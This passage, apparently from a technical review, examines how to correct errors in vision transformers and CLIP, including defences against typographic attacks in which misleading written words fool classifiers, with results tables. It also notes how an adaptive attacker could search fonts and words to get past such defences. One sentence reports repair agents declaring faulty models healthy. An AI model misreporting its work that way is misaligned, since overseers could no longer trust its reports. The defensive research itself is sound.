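Hufe and colleagues also attacked WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP's ViT-L for diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, by writing misleading diagnoses on the images. They used one of the datasets, ISIC2019, to search for a new set of heads.

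| Test set | No words | Words added | Words added, Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.80% | 55.19% | 70.92% |
| Melanoma | 84.10% | 62.10% | 81.40% |
| BCN20k | 31.99% | 19.65% | 26.46% |
| HAM10k | 35.66% | 19.48% | 24.42% |

The words lowered accuracy by about 22 points on each of the first two sets. On the Melanoma set, Dyslexify recovered 19.3 of those points. Accuracy without an attack fell by 0.33 points on ISIC2019 and rose on the other three. BCN20k and HAM10k are weaker tests than they appear, because ISIC2019 includes images from both.

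None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that defences are normally tested against such adaptive attacks, but call this "not feasible" here because typographic attacks are not differentiable, which means an attacker can't use gradients to improve them. An attacker could still try hundreds of words, fonts, sizes and positions on a copy of the dyslexic model and keep whatever works. Hufe and colleagues used three common fonts for their artificial attacks, so the results are little evidence of how the defence would hold up against such a search.

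### Finding text heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled images to check each head, and its score ignores what the head copies from the text patches. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, address both problems. They choose random directions u in a head's output space and calculate how much more attention to each patch would strengthen the output along u:

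attributionⱼ = wⱼ × (vⱼ · u − o · u)

Here wⱼ is the attention on patch j, vⱼ is the patch's value vector and o is the head's whole output. The attribution is high only if the head already attends to the patch and the patch contributes more than average along u. A head probably carries text if directions with high attribution on written words are common in it. In those heads, the method moves all of the class token's attention onto the class token itself, which is the α = 1 setting from Dyslexify. This doesn't work for vision-language models that read the patch tokens, so for those models Liu and colleagues silence the heads for every token.

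A second paper from the same team, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), replaces the random directions with sparse features learned separately for each head. It reports improvements of up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four sets of attacks, with a loss of up to 1% on ordinary images.

It also adds a switch. For each chosen head, the method measures the length φ of the vector that the head adds to the class token, and compares it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ over images without text. It intervenes only if

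(φ − μ) / σ > θ

where θ is a fixed threshold. The switch reduced the loss on ordinary images to nearly zero for every model. It works like the conditional correction for artefacts in skin photographs, but without a separate detector, and it likewise suits rare cues such as written words better than common backgrounds.

### Steering connections across all tokens

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) intervene much more widely. Their method, Vi-CD, treats attention heads and feed-forward steps as components of a graph. Each component's output stays in the running sum, so the component is connected to every later one that uses the sum.

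To find the connections behind an attack, Vi-CD runs CLIP's ViT-B/32 on pairs of images, one with the misleading word and one without. One connection at a time, it replaces the value passing along the connection with the value from the image without the word. If the scores barely change, Vi-CD discards the connection. The remaining connections form a circuit that can produce the attack's effect on its own.

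Żukowska and colleagues then apply a form of directional ablation to the components where the circuit's connections start. For each of these components, and for each of the 50 token positions, they compute the average difference v between its output with and without the word. They then change the output h to

h′ = h − α × max(0, c) × v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

Here α is the strength of the edit. Taking the maximum with zero means the edit acts only when h points towards the "word" side of v. The table shows average results for 13 attack words before and after steering. An attack succeeds if CLIP predicts the written word as the class.

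| Placement of the text | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border (bezel) | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the steering strength that reduces attack success by 90%, so the reduction is less impressive than it looks. The loss of clean accuracy is more informative. Steering against large or small words reduced clean accuracy by less than one and a half points, but steering against border text reduced it by more than seven. Żukowska and colleagues also extracted circuits for particular words and seem to have tested each circuit against its own word. An attacker could choose a word that the engineer hadn't prepared for, whereas Dyslexify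 uses the same heads for every word.

Steering random connections suppressed the attacks much less, which shows that the choice of connections matters. When Żukowska and colleagues steered strongly along connections outside the circuit, up to the middle layers, attacks became more successful than with no defence. The difference between steering weapon circuits and steering random connections was smaller when CLIP matched photographs to captions, some of which had weapon words inserted. Without steering, CLIP wrongly ranked a manipulated caption near the top for 11.7% of photographs. Steering weapon circuits reduced this to about 5%, and steering random connections reduced it to about 9%.

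Vi-CD could suppress typographic attacks even when it steered only connections into early layers. This is compatible with Dyslexify's finding that information about a word reaches the class token late, because Vi-CD also edits the patch tokens, which hold that information in earlier layers. Editing every token therefore gives an engineer more layers to choose from than editing only the class token.

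### When several routes carry the same information

Vi-CD doesn't find exactly the same circuit each time. Żukowska and colleagues searched repeatedly for the circuits that recognise particular classes, using a different sample of images each time, and measured how much the results overlapped:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

For circuits of the same class, the overlap was typically between 0.6 and 0.8, which means that two circuits of equal size share 75% to 89% of their connections. A stable core of 34.5% of connections appeared in at least 90% of the searches. Connections from attention heads were the least stable.

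Żukowska and colleagues interpret the differences as redundancy, meaning that several partly separate sets of connections can do the same job. Some of the differences may instead be noise in the search, since the overlap grew steadily as they increased the sample from 8 to 128 images. They measured overlap only for circuits that recognise classes, and the circuits behind typographic attacks may be more or less redundant.

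When connections are redundant, a circuit may be sufficient for an attack but not necessary for it. Suppose that connections A and B both carry the word "landbird" and either is enough to mislead the model. Vi-CD tests A first and discards it, because removing it changes nothing while B still works. It then keeps B, because nothing else now carries the word. The resulting circuit reproduces the attack, but cutting only B in the full network would not stop the attack, because A still works.

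Dyslexify's search has a related weakness. If silencing a head doesn't help when the search first tries it, the search skips that head and never tries it again. But if another head was carrying the same word, the skipped head could become important once the search silences the other one.

The results suggest that some information about words still reaches the class token. Blurring the words in the dyslexic ViT-G's input images raised its accuracy from 68.76% to 78.48%, so the words were still misleading it after the search had silenced 29 heads. The dyslexic ViT-bigG could still identify 54% of words from a short list. The silenced heads continue to update the patches, so information about a word can spread from patch to patch and then enter the class token through a head that normally carries other information.

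In language models, removing heads one at a time can miss such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three main heads for a task involving names and eight backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely distinguished the backups (AUC 0.60), while ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed gave an AUC of 0.94. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also found compensation in a vision model, one that combines attention with another kind of layer, and showed that it depended on what the removed blocks had computed, not just on the size of the change.

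Silencing heads can sometimes improve a model. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the 144 heads of a CLIP model one at a time and found that removing a single harmful head could improve image-text retrieval by up to 1.2%. Removing all the harmful heads together improved it further. An engineer who has silenced the main location heads for the gull can therefore reasonably test the remaining heads again, including those that made no difference the first time.

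## Whether the fault lies in the class token, and what else could be edited

Even if silencing a location head or subtracting "forest" makes the model classify the gull correctly, the fault may not have been in the class token. Such a model computes every prediction from its final class token, so some edit there can change any prediction, wherever the fault arose.

### Why a successful edit doesn't locate the fault

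At least three faults could cause the model to classify the gull as a landbird. The patch tokens may not have encoded the bird's shape properly. Attention may have copied too much from the bamboo and too little from the bird into the class token. Or the final class token z may contain information about both the bird and the forest, but the classifier gives the forest too much weight.

The same edit can correct the answer in all three cases. Let w be the classifier's waterbird row minus its landbird row, and let s be the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit, which is negative for the gull. The shortest edit that brings s up to zero is

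δ = −(s / ‖w‖²) w

and anything slightly longer in that direction changes the answer. The formula contains only the score and the classifier's weights. Neither the success of an edit nor its small size therefore shows which fault was responsible. In the earlier example with two numbers for shape and background, the gull scored −1 and w was (1, 2), so the shortest edit is (0.2, 0.4). It changes the shape as well as the background, although the shape was already right.

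### Locating a fact and editing it

The most direct tests of this inference come from language models, not vision transformers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which involved adding noise to the words naming the subject, so that the correct answer became less probable, and then restoring the original feed-forward activity in five neighbouring layers at a time. The more of the lost probability this recovered, the more of the fact those layers seemed to carry.

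They then edited the facts with ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing one feed-forward matrix. With p for the probability of the new, deliberately false answer, they measured success as

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

ROME's rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

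Scores were so close to the maximum that tracing had little variation to explain, but Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods and a second model. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what others supply.

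Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at a given place in a language model. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as adjusting the full model.

There is a hint of the same thing in a vision transformer. When Osial and colleagues corrected merged networks, editing one patch token in the middle of the sequence worked almost as well as editing the class token. Before blaming the class token, an engineer should at least try edits of similar size elsewhere.

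### Patching through a dormant pathway

Activation patching looks like stronger evidence, because it copies a value that the network itself produced. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that copying only part of a vector can still mislead. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input x by way of three internal numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

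output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output, because h₁ varies without affecting the output and h₂, which could affect it, is always zero. Suppose x is 1 and a researcher patches in the value from a run where x was 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). This changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, matching the other run, even though h₃ is unchanged. The patch uses the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, which activates what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

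They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences where the task is to identify which of two people received something. They trained two directions to make the model choose the wrong name when patched, one in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and one in the residual stream. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

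| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction, which the next matrix ignores. Patching the whole layer even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. They also showed that ROME's weight edits closely resemble edits along a single direction with a large disconnected part. This would explain why ROME succeeds in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

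Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a good direction will usually overlap with directions the next layer ignores, because inputs can also vary along those ignored directions. Their example is h₃ itself, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject h₃ even though it is the one number that carries the signal.

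However, that figure depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling the vector to length one would strengthen their case, but the rescaled patch changes h to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives an output of 5. The rescaled test accepts both h₃ and the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), whose remaining part points the same way, so the test can't distinguish them in this tiny network.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The feed-forward patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may share one signal, so a partial effect can matter. Wu and colleagues also point out that each direction for facts came from a single pair of facts and might not work for any others. The two teams agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues'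 own search found a direction that worked in 70% of cases.

### What this means for the final class token

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream because every update to a token must pass through it. This favours editing the class token's residual stream over editing the output of one component. In the middle layers, however, information can still bypass the class token through the patch tokens.

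After the last layer, information can reach the output only through the class token. But a two-class classifier has the same weakness as the tiny network, because its answer depends on only one direction of z and the other 767 can vary without affecting it. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W can respond to all 768 directions.

Suppose the two numbers in z are plumage and forest, and the classifier uses only plumage. A dark gull in a forest is at (−0.5, 1). Its dark plumage gives it a score of −0.5, so the model misclassifies it as a landbird. The engineer finds a direction, (0.71, −0.71), that separates forest photographs from the rest, and ablates it. This moves the gull to (0.25, 0.25), and the model now classifies it correctly, although the forest never influenced the prediction. The same edit would move a landbird in a forest from (−0.8, 1) to (0.1, 0.1), and the model would misclassify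 a bird it had previously classified correctly.

Changing the photograph is a better test of the cause. If the engineer pastes the gull onto water and the model still calls it a landbird, the forest alone doesn't explain the mistake, even if the edit corrected it. This test wouldn't show which part of the network caused the mistake, but that may not matter if another correction works.

### Retraining the classifier

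To find out whether z already holds the right features, the engineer can freeze the network and train a new classifier on balanced data, in which the background no longer predicts the class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued for this approach in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. If the new classifier classifies all four groups of birds well, the features were in z and the old W gave them the wrong weights. If it fails even with plenty of images, z lacks the features or holds them in a form that a linear classifier can't use. A fixed edit to z would then fail too, since it amounts to using a different linear classifier.

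Retraining takes little compute, because W and b contain only 1,538 numbers for two classes and the frozen network has to process each image just once. Balanced data is harder to get. Only 56 training images show waterbirds on land, so a set with equal numbers from all four groups can have at most 224 images. A linear classifier on 768 numbers can usually fit any labelling of 224 images perfectly, even a random one. The engineer therefore needs a penalty on large weights and separate test images from every group. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) describes a method with the same goal that doesn't need group labels.

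A new classifier can do very badly if it learns the shortcut. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, trained one on the class token of CLIP's ViT-B/32 to recognise grey hair in CelebA, where hair colour was linked to gender. It was right for 99.67% of grey-haired men and the same share of women with other hair colours, but for only 15.85% of men with other hair colours and 19.68% of grey-haired women, so it had practically learned to identify gender. They didn't retrain it on balanced groups, which would have shown whether the token also held hair colour in a usable form.

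For some tasks, such as the one Michalkiewicz and colleagues set, the summary vector barely reflects the detail that determines the correct answer, so retraining the classifier can't be enough. Repairing this fault requires access to the patches or a change to the network.

### Editing the weights

Weight editing changes a few of a network's weights to correct a known error, ideally correcting similar images too and leaving the classification of others unchanged. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) first compared places to edit in ViT-B/16. They fine-tuned three neighbouring layers at a time, using 100 photographs of volleyball that the network had labelled as basketball. Editing the attention steps caused more errors on unrelated images. Editing the feed-forward networks in layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting the target errors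 and preserving other classifications.

To narrow the choice further, a second network picks weights within those layers, using the image's final class token as its input. It was trained on photographs with a piece of another photograph pasted on, which disturbed the prediction. It learned to pick weights whose adjustment would restore the original prediction. To correct a real error, the engineer supplies the right label and fine-tunes only the chosen weights, without needing stored training images.

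Yang and colleagues tested single edits on 2,354 misclassified photographs, 860 generated oil paintings and 1,092 generated images with stage lighting. Most methods corrected nearly every target image. The difficulty was correcting similar images without changing predictions on 2,071 borderline images from elsewhere. Their own method gave the best trade-off. ROME transferred poorly to vision transformers. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains few weights, preserved predictions on other images but didn't generalise well.

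The experiments also show that the location of an edit matters when few weights can be changed. Choosing weights at random did clearly worse than the learned choice only when the edit was restricted to less than about 1.65% of the model's weights. With larger edits, many locations worked about as well, which fits the findings from language models.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *X-Edit*, tried to protect existing predictions more directly in medical vision transformers. They choose three layers for each error by causal tracing. They also collect the class tokens that enter the feed-forward networks for 500 correctly classified images, called anchors, and put them in the columns of a matrix K₀. If ΔW is the proposed change to a weight matrix W, they multiply it by a projection P that removes every direction the anchors use:

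(W + ΔW P) K₀ = W K₀

The edited matrix gives the anchors' class tokens the same output as before. The table compares this method, X-Edit, with three others. Each cell gives the number of targeted errors corrected and the percentage-point change in accuracy on separate test images.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Yang and colleagues | X-Edit | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 93 of 93 (−4.04) | 77 of 93 (−28.38) | 92 of 93 (−1.00) | 93 of 93 (−0.30) |
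| Retina | 38 of 38 (−3.50) | 27 of 38 (−9.25) | 38 of 38 (−0.50) | 38 of 38 (+1.50) |
| Liver, first task | 11 of 11 (−29.79) | 6 of 11 (−33.33) | 11 of 11 (−5.68) | 10 of 11 (−11.35) |
| Liver, second task | 8 of 8 (−56.74) | 1 of 8 (0.00) | 8 of 8 (−4.25) | 4 of 8 (−1.42) |

X-Edit corrected nearly every target with much less damage than fine-tuning, and took between 0.18 and 1.31 seconds per error. Yang and colleagues designed their method for one edit at a time, so correcting dozens of errors may be an unfair test of it. X-Edit still did some damage. In the second liver task, it corrected eight errors, but accuracy on the 141 test images fell by 4.25 points, or about six correct answers.

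The protection is also incomplete because K₀ contains only class tokens, while a feed-forward network applies the same weights to patch tokens and class tokens alike. The edit can therefore change an anchor's patch tokens, and later attention can carry that change back to the anchor's class token. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also don't compare the layers chosen by tracing with randomly chosen ones, so their results don't show that tracing helped.

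*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) edits a whole class at once by changing its internal representation, either directly or by writing the change into the weights. It reports that other classes stay unaffected. This approach would be better suited to an error that affects most gulls than to one that affects only gulls in forests.

*Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026) tests AI agents that repair models with known faults by rewriting their weights. On classifiers and a segmentation model with faults outside a prepared library, the agents did far better than fine-tuning and other uninformed remedies, except when weights were out of order or several faults occurred together. On an object detector, they repaired only two faults, both in the output format. Some agents declared a faulty model healthy. When the fault is known,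 researchers can check the diagnosis as well as the corrected answer, which is rarely possible with class-token edits.

### Correcting the network during training

An engineer with the original training data can also change how the class token forms. Chen, Jia and colleagues, in *ViT-Calibrator* (2024), fine-tune a network in two stages. The first adds a module that feeds information from the last layer back to earlier layers, so that the tokens there give more weight to the main object. The second estimates which dimensions of the class token matter for each class and trains the network to suppress the rest. For a token z, the training loss is

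loss = classification loss + λ × ‖z_student − mask ⊙ z_teacher‖²

The teacher is a copy of the network, and the mask zeroes the dimensions judged irrelevant to the image's class. The number λ controls how strongly the student has to match the result.

On ImageNet, the two stages together raised accuracy from 72.17% to 74.19% for DeiT-T, a very small model, but by only 0.19 points for the large Eva-L. The feedback stage alone helped all seven models more than the class-token stage alone, with gains of 0.24 to 1.67 points compared with 0.05 to 0.42. On CIFAR-100, the class-token stage did slightly better for six of the seven. Adjusting the class token was therefore not consistently better, even when the network could be retrained around it.

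Applying the masks directly appeared to improve accuracy by 10–20%. But choosing a mask for the image's true class gives the model part of the answer, and Chen, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models often do worse than the directly applied masks. Their module also adds computation to every prediction. They measured general accuracy, so the results don't show whether the method would correct a particular bias, such as the forest. For that purpose, the retraining method of Sagawa and colleagues has much better evidence.

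### Replacing misleading patches

If the misleading information is still in a few patch tokens, the engineer can remove it before the class token collects it. Chen, Yang and colleagues find such tokens by describing each one in words. They pass a token through the remaining layers of CLIP with attention between tokens switched off, so that it can't pick up anything from its neighbours, and use the text vector closest to the result as its description. If that description is "word" or "text", they replace the token with zeros. Later layers may still attend to the zeroed token, but it no longer carries the word.

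One test used 100 satellite photographs of forests with the word "ocean" added. CLIP recognised the forest in 1% of them without the edit and in 98% with it. Removing the same number of random tokens gave 17%. On ImageNet photographs from ten classes, each with the name of another class written on it, the edit raised accuracy from 54.0% to 88.8%, while accuracy on the original photographs fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. A variant that adds a little noise while reading the tokens did slightly better under attack and replaced an average of only about half a token per layer in the satellite test.

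The edits can also change what the model recognises. Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced tokens described as cars in highway photographs with tokens described as aeroplanes from airport photographs. With the added noise, CLIP then labelled 95% of the highways as airports, compared with 18% after random replacements. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify influential tokens, but it also shows that an edit can produce a wrong answer as readily as a right one.

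For grey hair, they zeroed the tokens in layer 12 that didn't match any hair-related description and trained the classifier on the resulting class tokens. They didn't edit the class token directly, to avoid losing too much information. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 15.85% to 66.56%, while accuracy for grey-haired men fell by 2.44 points. The edit zeroed about 44 of the 49 patches on average, so it was more like selecting the hair than removing a cue.

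This method needs no labelled images to find the tokens, only a suitable vocabulary. It takes more computation, because reading every token after each of the first 11 layers of a 12-layer network requires up to 66 extra passes through a layer without attention, compared with 12 passes in a normal run. Removing bamboo is also riskier than removing a written word, because background patches may also hold information about the bird.

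### Choosing a correction

For the gull, retraining the classifier is the best first step if the engineer has enough images of birds on mismatched backgrounds. If retraining works, a class-token edit may achieve something similar with less data. If it fails on held-out images despite enough training data, the engineer should look at the patches or the weights. The table compares five options for each of four aims.

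| Option | One known error | Systematic bias | Attack | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the class token | Easy, but says little about the cause | Worth trying if a direction isolates the cue | Promising against written words | Cheap, with large gains for some changes, such as low contrast |
| Retrain the classifier | Poor fit: one image is too little data | Best first choice with balanced, labelled images | Little evidence | Needs labelled images from the new conditions |
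| Edit the weights | Best fit, with tests for newly broken predictions | Possible for groups of similar errors | Little evidence | Can help images that share the same change |
| Correct during training | Too costly | Strong results with background labels | Little evidence | Small general gains, mostly in small models |
| Replace patches | Possible if a few patches mislead the model | Promising when combined with a new classifier | Strong results against written words | Poor fit if the change affects every patch |

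## Risks of relying on a one-token correction

Suppose the engineer subtracts "forest" from the class token and the gull's label changes to "waterbird". Worst-group accuracy rises on the test set, so the team deploys the edit. Problems can still arise in parts of the system that the test didn't cover, and some are harder to notice because the edit works.

### Systems that read other tokens

Teams often use one image encoder for several jobs. An edit to the final class token reaches only the jobs that use that token:

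| System | What it reads | Effect of editing the final class token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, or CLIP with text classes | class token | full |
| DINOv2's ready-made classifier | class token and patch average | partial |
| Classifier on the patch average | patch tokens | none |
| Segmentation | each patch token separately | none |
| LLaVA-style vision-language model | patch tokens | none |

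In the case described in the second row, an engineer who looks only at the class token could wrongly conclude that an edit has worked. Suppose the class token contributes −1 to the waterbird-minus-landbird score and the patch average contributes −0.8. Raising the class token's contribution to 0.5 would correct the label in an ordinary classifier, which reads only the class token. Here the total is still −0.3, so the model still labels the gull a landbird. The rows for averaged readouts and segmentation follow from the formulas, not from an experiment.

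LLaVA is a widely copied design for models that answer questions about pictures. As *CompoDistill* (2025) describes it, a vision encoder V turns the image into patch features, and an adapter P converts these into vectors that a language model can take in alongside the question:

visual tokens = P(V(image))

The final class token doesn't appear in this formula, so editing it can't change the answer. The team's classifier could label the gull a waterbird while its chat assistant, using the same encoder, calls it a landbird. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out a related mismatch between CLIP's training, which aligns the whole image with its text, and the language model's input, which consists of local patch tokens.

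An edit to the class token at an earlier layer can reach the patch tokens, because they copy from it, but the engineer has little control over what they receive. Dyslexify stops certain attention heads from writing to the class token. Hufe and colleagues warn that written words can still pass through the patch tokens to LLaVA and to IP adapters, which let a picture guide an image generator. Yet they describe their released models as drop-in replacements for a broad range of safety-critical applications. A team that put one into a vision-language system might get much less protection than it expected.

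Extending the edit to every token doesn't automatically solve this. Liu and colleagues, who used random directions to find text heads, silenced those heads for every token in seven vision-language models, then asked multiple-choice questions about images with misleading words added. Average accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points, depending on the model. In CLIP classifiers, where they changed only the class token's attention, the gains were 7.7 to 36.1 points. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gains in the vision-language models may be small because the language model can read the image patches directly. A patch that shows part of a word contains evidence of that word even if no specialised head copies it anywhere.

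The limited reach also has an advantage. Editing the class token after the last layer leaves the patch tokens unchanged, so the team has no reason to retest the accuracy of systems that use only patch tokens. Fine-tuning the encoder would change the patch tokens too, and the team would need to retest every system that uses them.

### Newly broken predictions

Suppose the bird classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 test images. The edit corrects 40 mistakes and breaks 25 correct answers, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. That gain of 1.5 points is compatible with a large loss for one kind of bird:

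| Images | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 woodpeckers in forests | 95 (95%) | 70 (70%) |
| 900 other images | 805 (89.4%) | 845 (93.9%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 915 (91.5%) |

All 25 predictions that the edit newly broke were for images of woodpeckers, which is plausible if the edit removes evidence that the model was correctly using to recognize them. The overall gain is also uncertain. If the edit were equally likely to correct or break each prediction it changed, a split at least as uneven as 40 corrected to 25 broken would occur about 8% of the time.

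Research on model updates has measured this kind of damage, known as negative flips. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on half of ImageNet's classes and replaced it with a larger ResNet-50 trained on all of them. On the original classes, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. But 6.14% of the images went from right to wrong, which means about 9.4% went from wrong to right. The update broke roughly two predictions for every three it corrected, close to the ratio in the bird example.

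Another of their experiments is closer to a class-token edit, because a fixed edit to the final class token amounts to changing the classifier. They kept a ViT-B/32 frozen and retrained only its classifier on CIFAR-100, again going from half the classes to all of them. On the original classes, 7.08% of images went from right to wrong, and only about 0.9% went from wrong to right. The new classes probably account for much of this damage because they added more possible wrong answers, so an edit that adds no classes should do less harm. Still, the result shows that a network can lose many correct answers without any change to its internal vectors.

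Some edits have also reduced accuracy in tests. One edit that Gupta and colleagues tested on UTKFace lowered worst-group accuracy below chance. VS2, which amplifies sparse features of the class token, lowered accuracy in some classes, and Chatzoudis and colleagues recommend auditing each class before any safety-critical use. Averages across models can also hide larger losses. One version of the later head-silencing method from Liu and colleagues, which uses sparse features, lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 1.0 point across five CLIP models, but by 2.9 points on the most affected model.

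Predicting which answers will break would help engineers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to do this for updates to language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved 43 to 125 of the problems analyzed, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of these. Low confidence only partly explained the failures. Measures of how far the update had changed a model's output helped on harder mathematics and code, but no measure was best for every update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

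For a fixed edit after the last layer, the engineer can do better, because the edit adds the same number sₖ to the logit of class k for every image. Define an image's margin as

margin = logit of the right class − highest other logit

If an edit adds sₖ to the logit of each class k, it can break a correct prediction only if the prediction's margin is no larger than the highest sₖ minus the lowest. For example, if the edit adds 0.5 to "waterbird" and subtracts 1 from "landbird", every correct prediction with a margin above 1.5 stays correct. The engineer can use stored logits to find the correctly classified images with margins of 1.5 or less, without running the network again.

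In deployment, the system can also compute the edited and unedited answers from one run of the network, whereas comparing a retrained network with its predecessor requires running both. The system can record both answers and send disagreements to a person. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes work that sets an explicit limit when training the new model, requiring newly broken predictions to stay at zero or below a fixed rate. An engineer could impose the same limit when choosing the direction and strength of an edit.

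### A shortcut that returns

Subtracting "forest" from the final class token leaves "forest" in the bamboo patches, and the network still copies it into the class token for every new photograph. The correction works only while the subtraction matches what the network copies.

The earlier example with two numbers shows how it can stop working. There the score is shape + 2 × background, and adding 0.75 to the background number raised the gull's score from −1 to 0.5. Now suppose that a new camera is set in denser forest, where the background number is −1.5. With the edit still on, the score is

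1 + 2 × (−1.5 + 0.75) = −0.5

and the same gull is a landbird again. Directional ablation would handle this case, because it removes the background number whatever its size. But it could fail in a pine forest if the network represents pines along a somewhat different direction from bamboo.

Typographic attacks are evidence that a shortcut can survive a successful correction. When Liu and colleagues silenced the text heads they had found with random directions, ViT-L/14's accuracy on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues rose from 51.7% to 68.3%. The model still answered with the written word for 31.1% of them, down from 47.8%. ViT-B/16 did so for only 11.7%, so how much of the shortcut remains depends heavily on the model.

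The edit also makes the remaining problem less visible. Before the correction, misclassified gulls would appear in error reports, and someone might collect photographs of waterbirds on land and retrain the classifier. Once most of those errors disappear, the case for that work looks weaker, although the network depends on the background as much as before. If the edit later fails in the denser forest, the team may treat the errors as a new fault. The experiments on class-token edits didn't measure this risk, which depends on how people respond to error reports.

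A one-token correction makes it unusually easy to keep tracking the errors it was meant to fix. The team can keep recording what the model would have answered without the correction and check a sample of those answers each month. If the unedited model's error rate stays high, the shortcut still needs a proper repair. A team that retrains can keep the old weights to do the same, but it has to store and run a second network.

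### Explanations of a different model

People who review a model's decisions often use heat maps that show which parts of the image mattered. If the mapping software runs the original network, the map explains a model that is no longer in use. In the two-number example, the original model's score for the gull consists of +1 from shape and −2 from background. After the background is ablated, the score consists of +1 and 0. A reviewer using the old map would see that the forest outweighed the bird, even though the forest had no effect on the edited model's label.

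An attention map drawn with the edit turned on may still not show the edit's effect. The map shows the weights that the class token gives to the patches, and an edit after the last layer comes too late to change them. The maps with and without the edit are therefore identical, even when the predicted labels differ.

Gradient maps also fail to show some corrections. They measure how much a logit would change if each pixel changed slightly. Adding a fixed vector v to the final class token adds the constant Wv to the logits, where W is the classifier's weight matrix, and constants don't affect gradients. The gradient map for "waterbird" therefore stays the same even when the added vector changes the model's answer to "waterbird". Ablating a direction from the token does change the gradients, because it has the same effect as removing that direction from the classifier's weights.

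An attention map made before the edit can be more obviously wrong when the edit acts on attention heads. In Dyslexify's strongest setting, the chosen heads put all of the class token's attention on the class token itself. The earlier map could show a written word as the brightest area in one of these heads, although the edited head takes nothing from that word.

These arguments rest on the formulas, not on studies of reviewers who used the wrong map. The maps also had problems before any edit. Lappe and Giese found that last-layer attention maps don't reflect how the largest DINOv2 models form their class tokens. A map that looks right is therefore weak evidence that a correction works as intended. Lappe and Giese argue that future models should omit registers and the class token's skip connections.

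For a fixed edit, the engineer can give the reviewer the vector's contribution to the score as a single number, which is more exact than a map. For the gull, the engineer could log a contribution of −1 from the image and +1.5 from the correction. Retraining can change many weights at once and mix the correction with everything else the network computes, so there is no separate contribution to report.

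### Who can write to the vector

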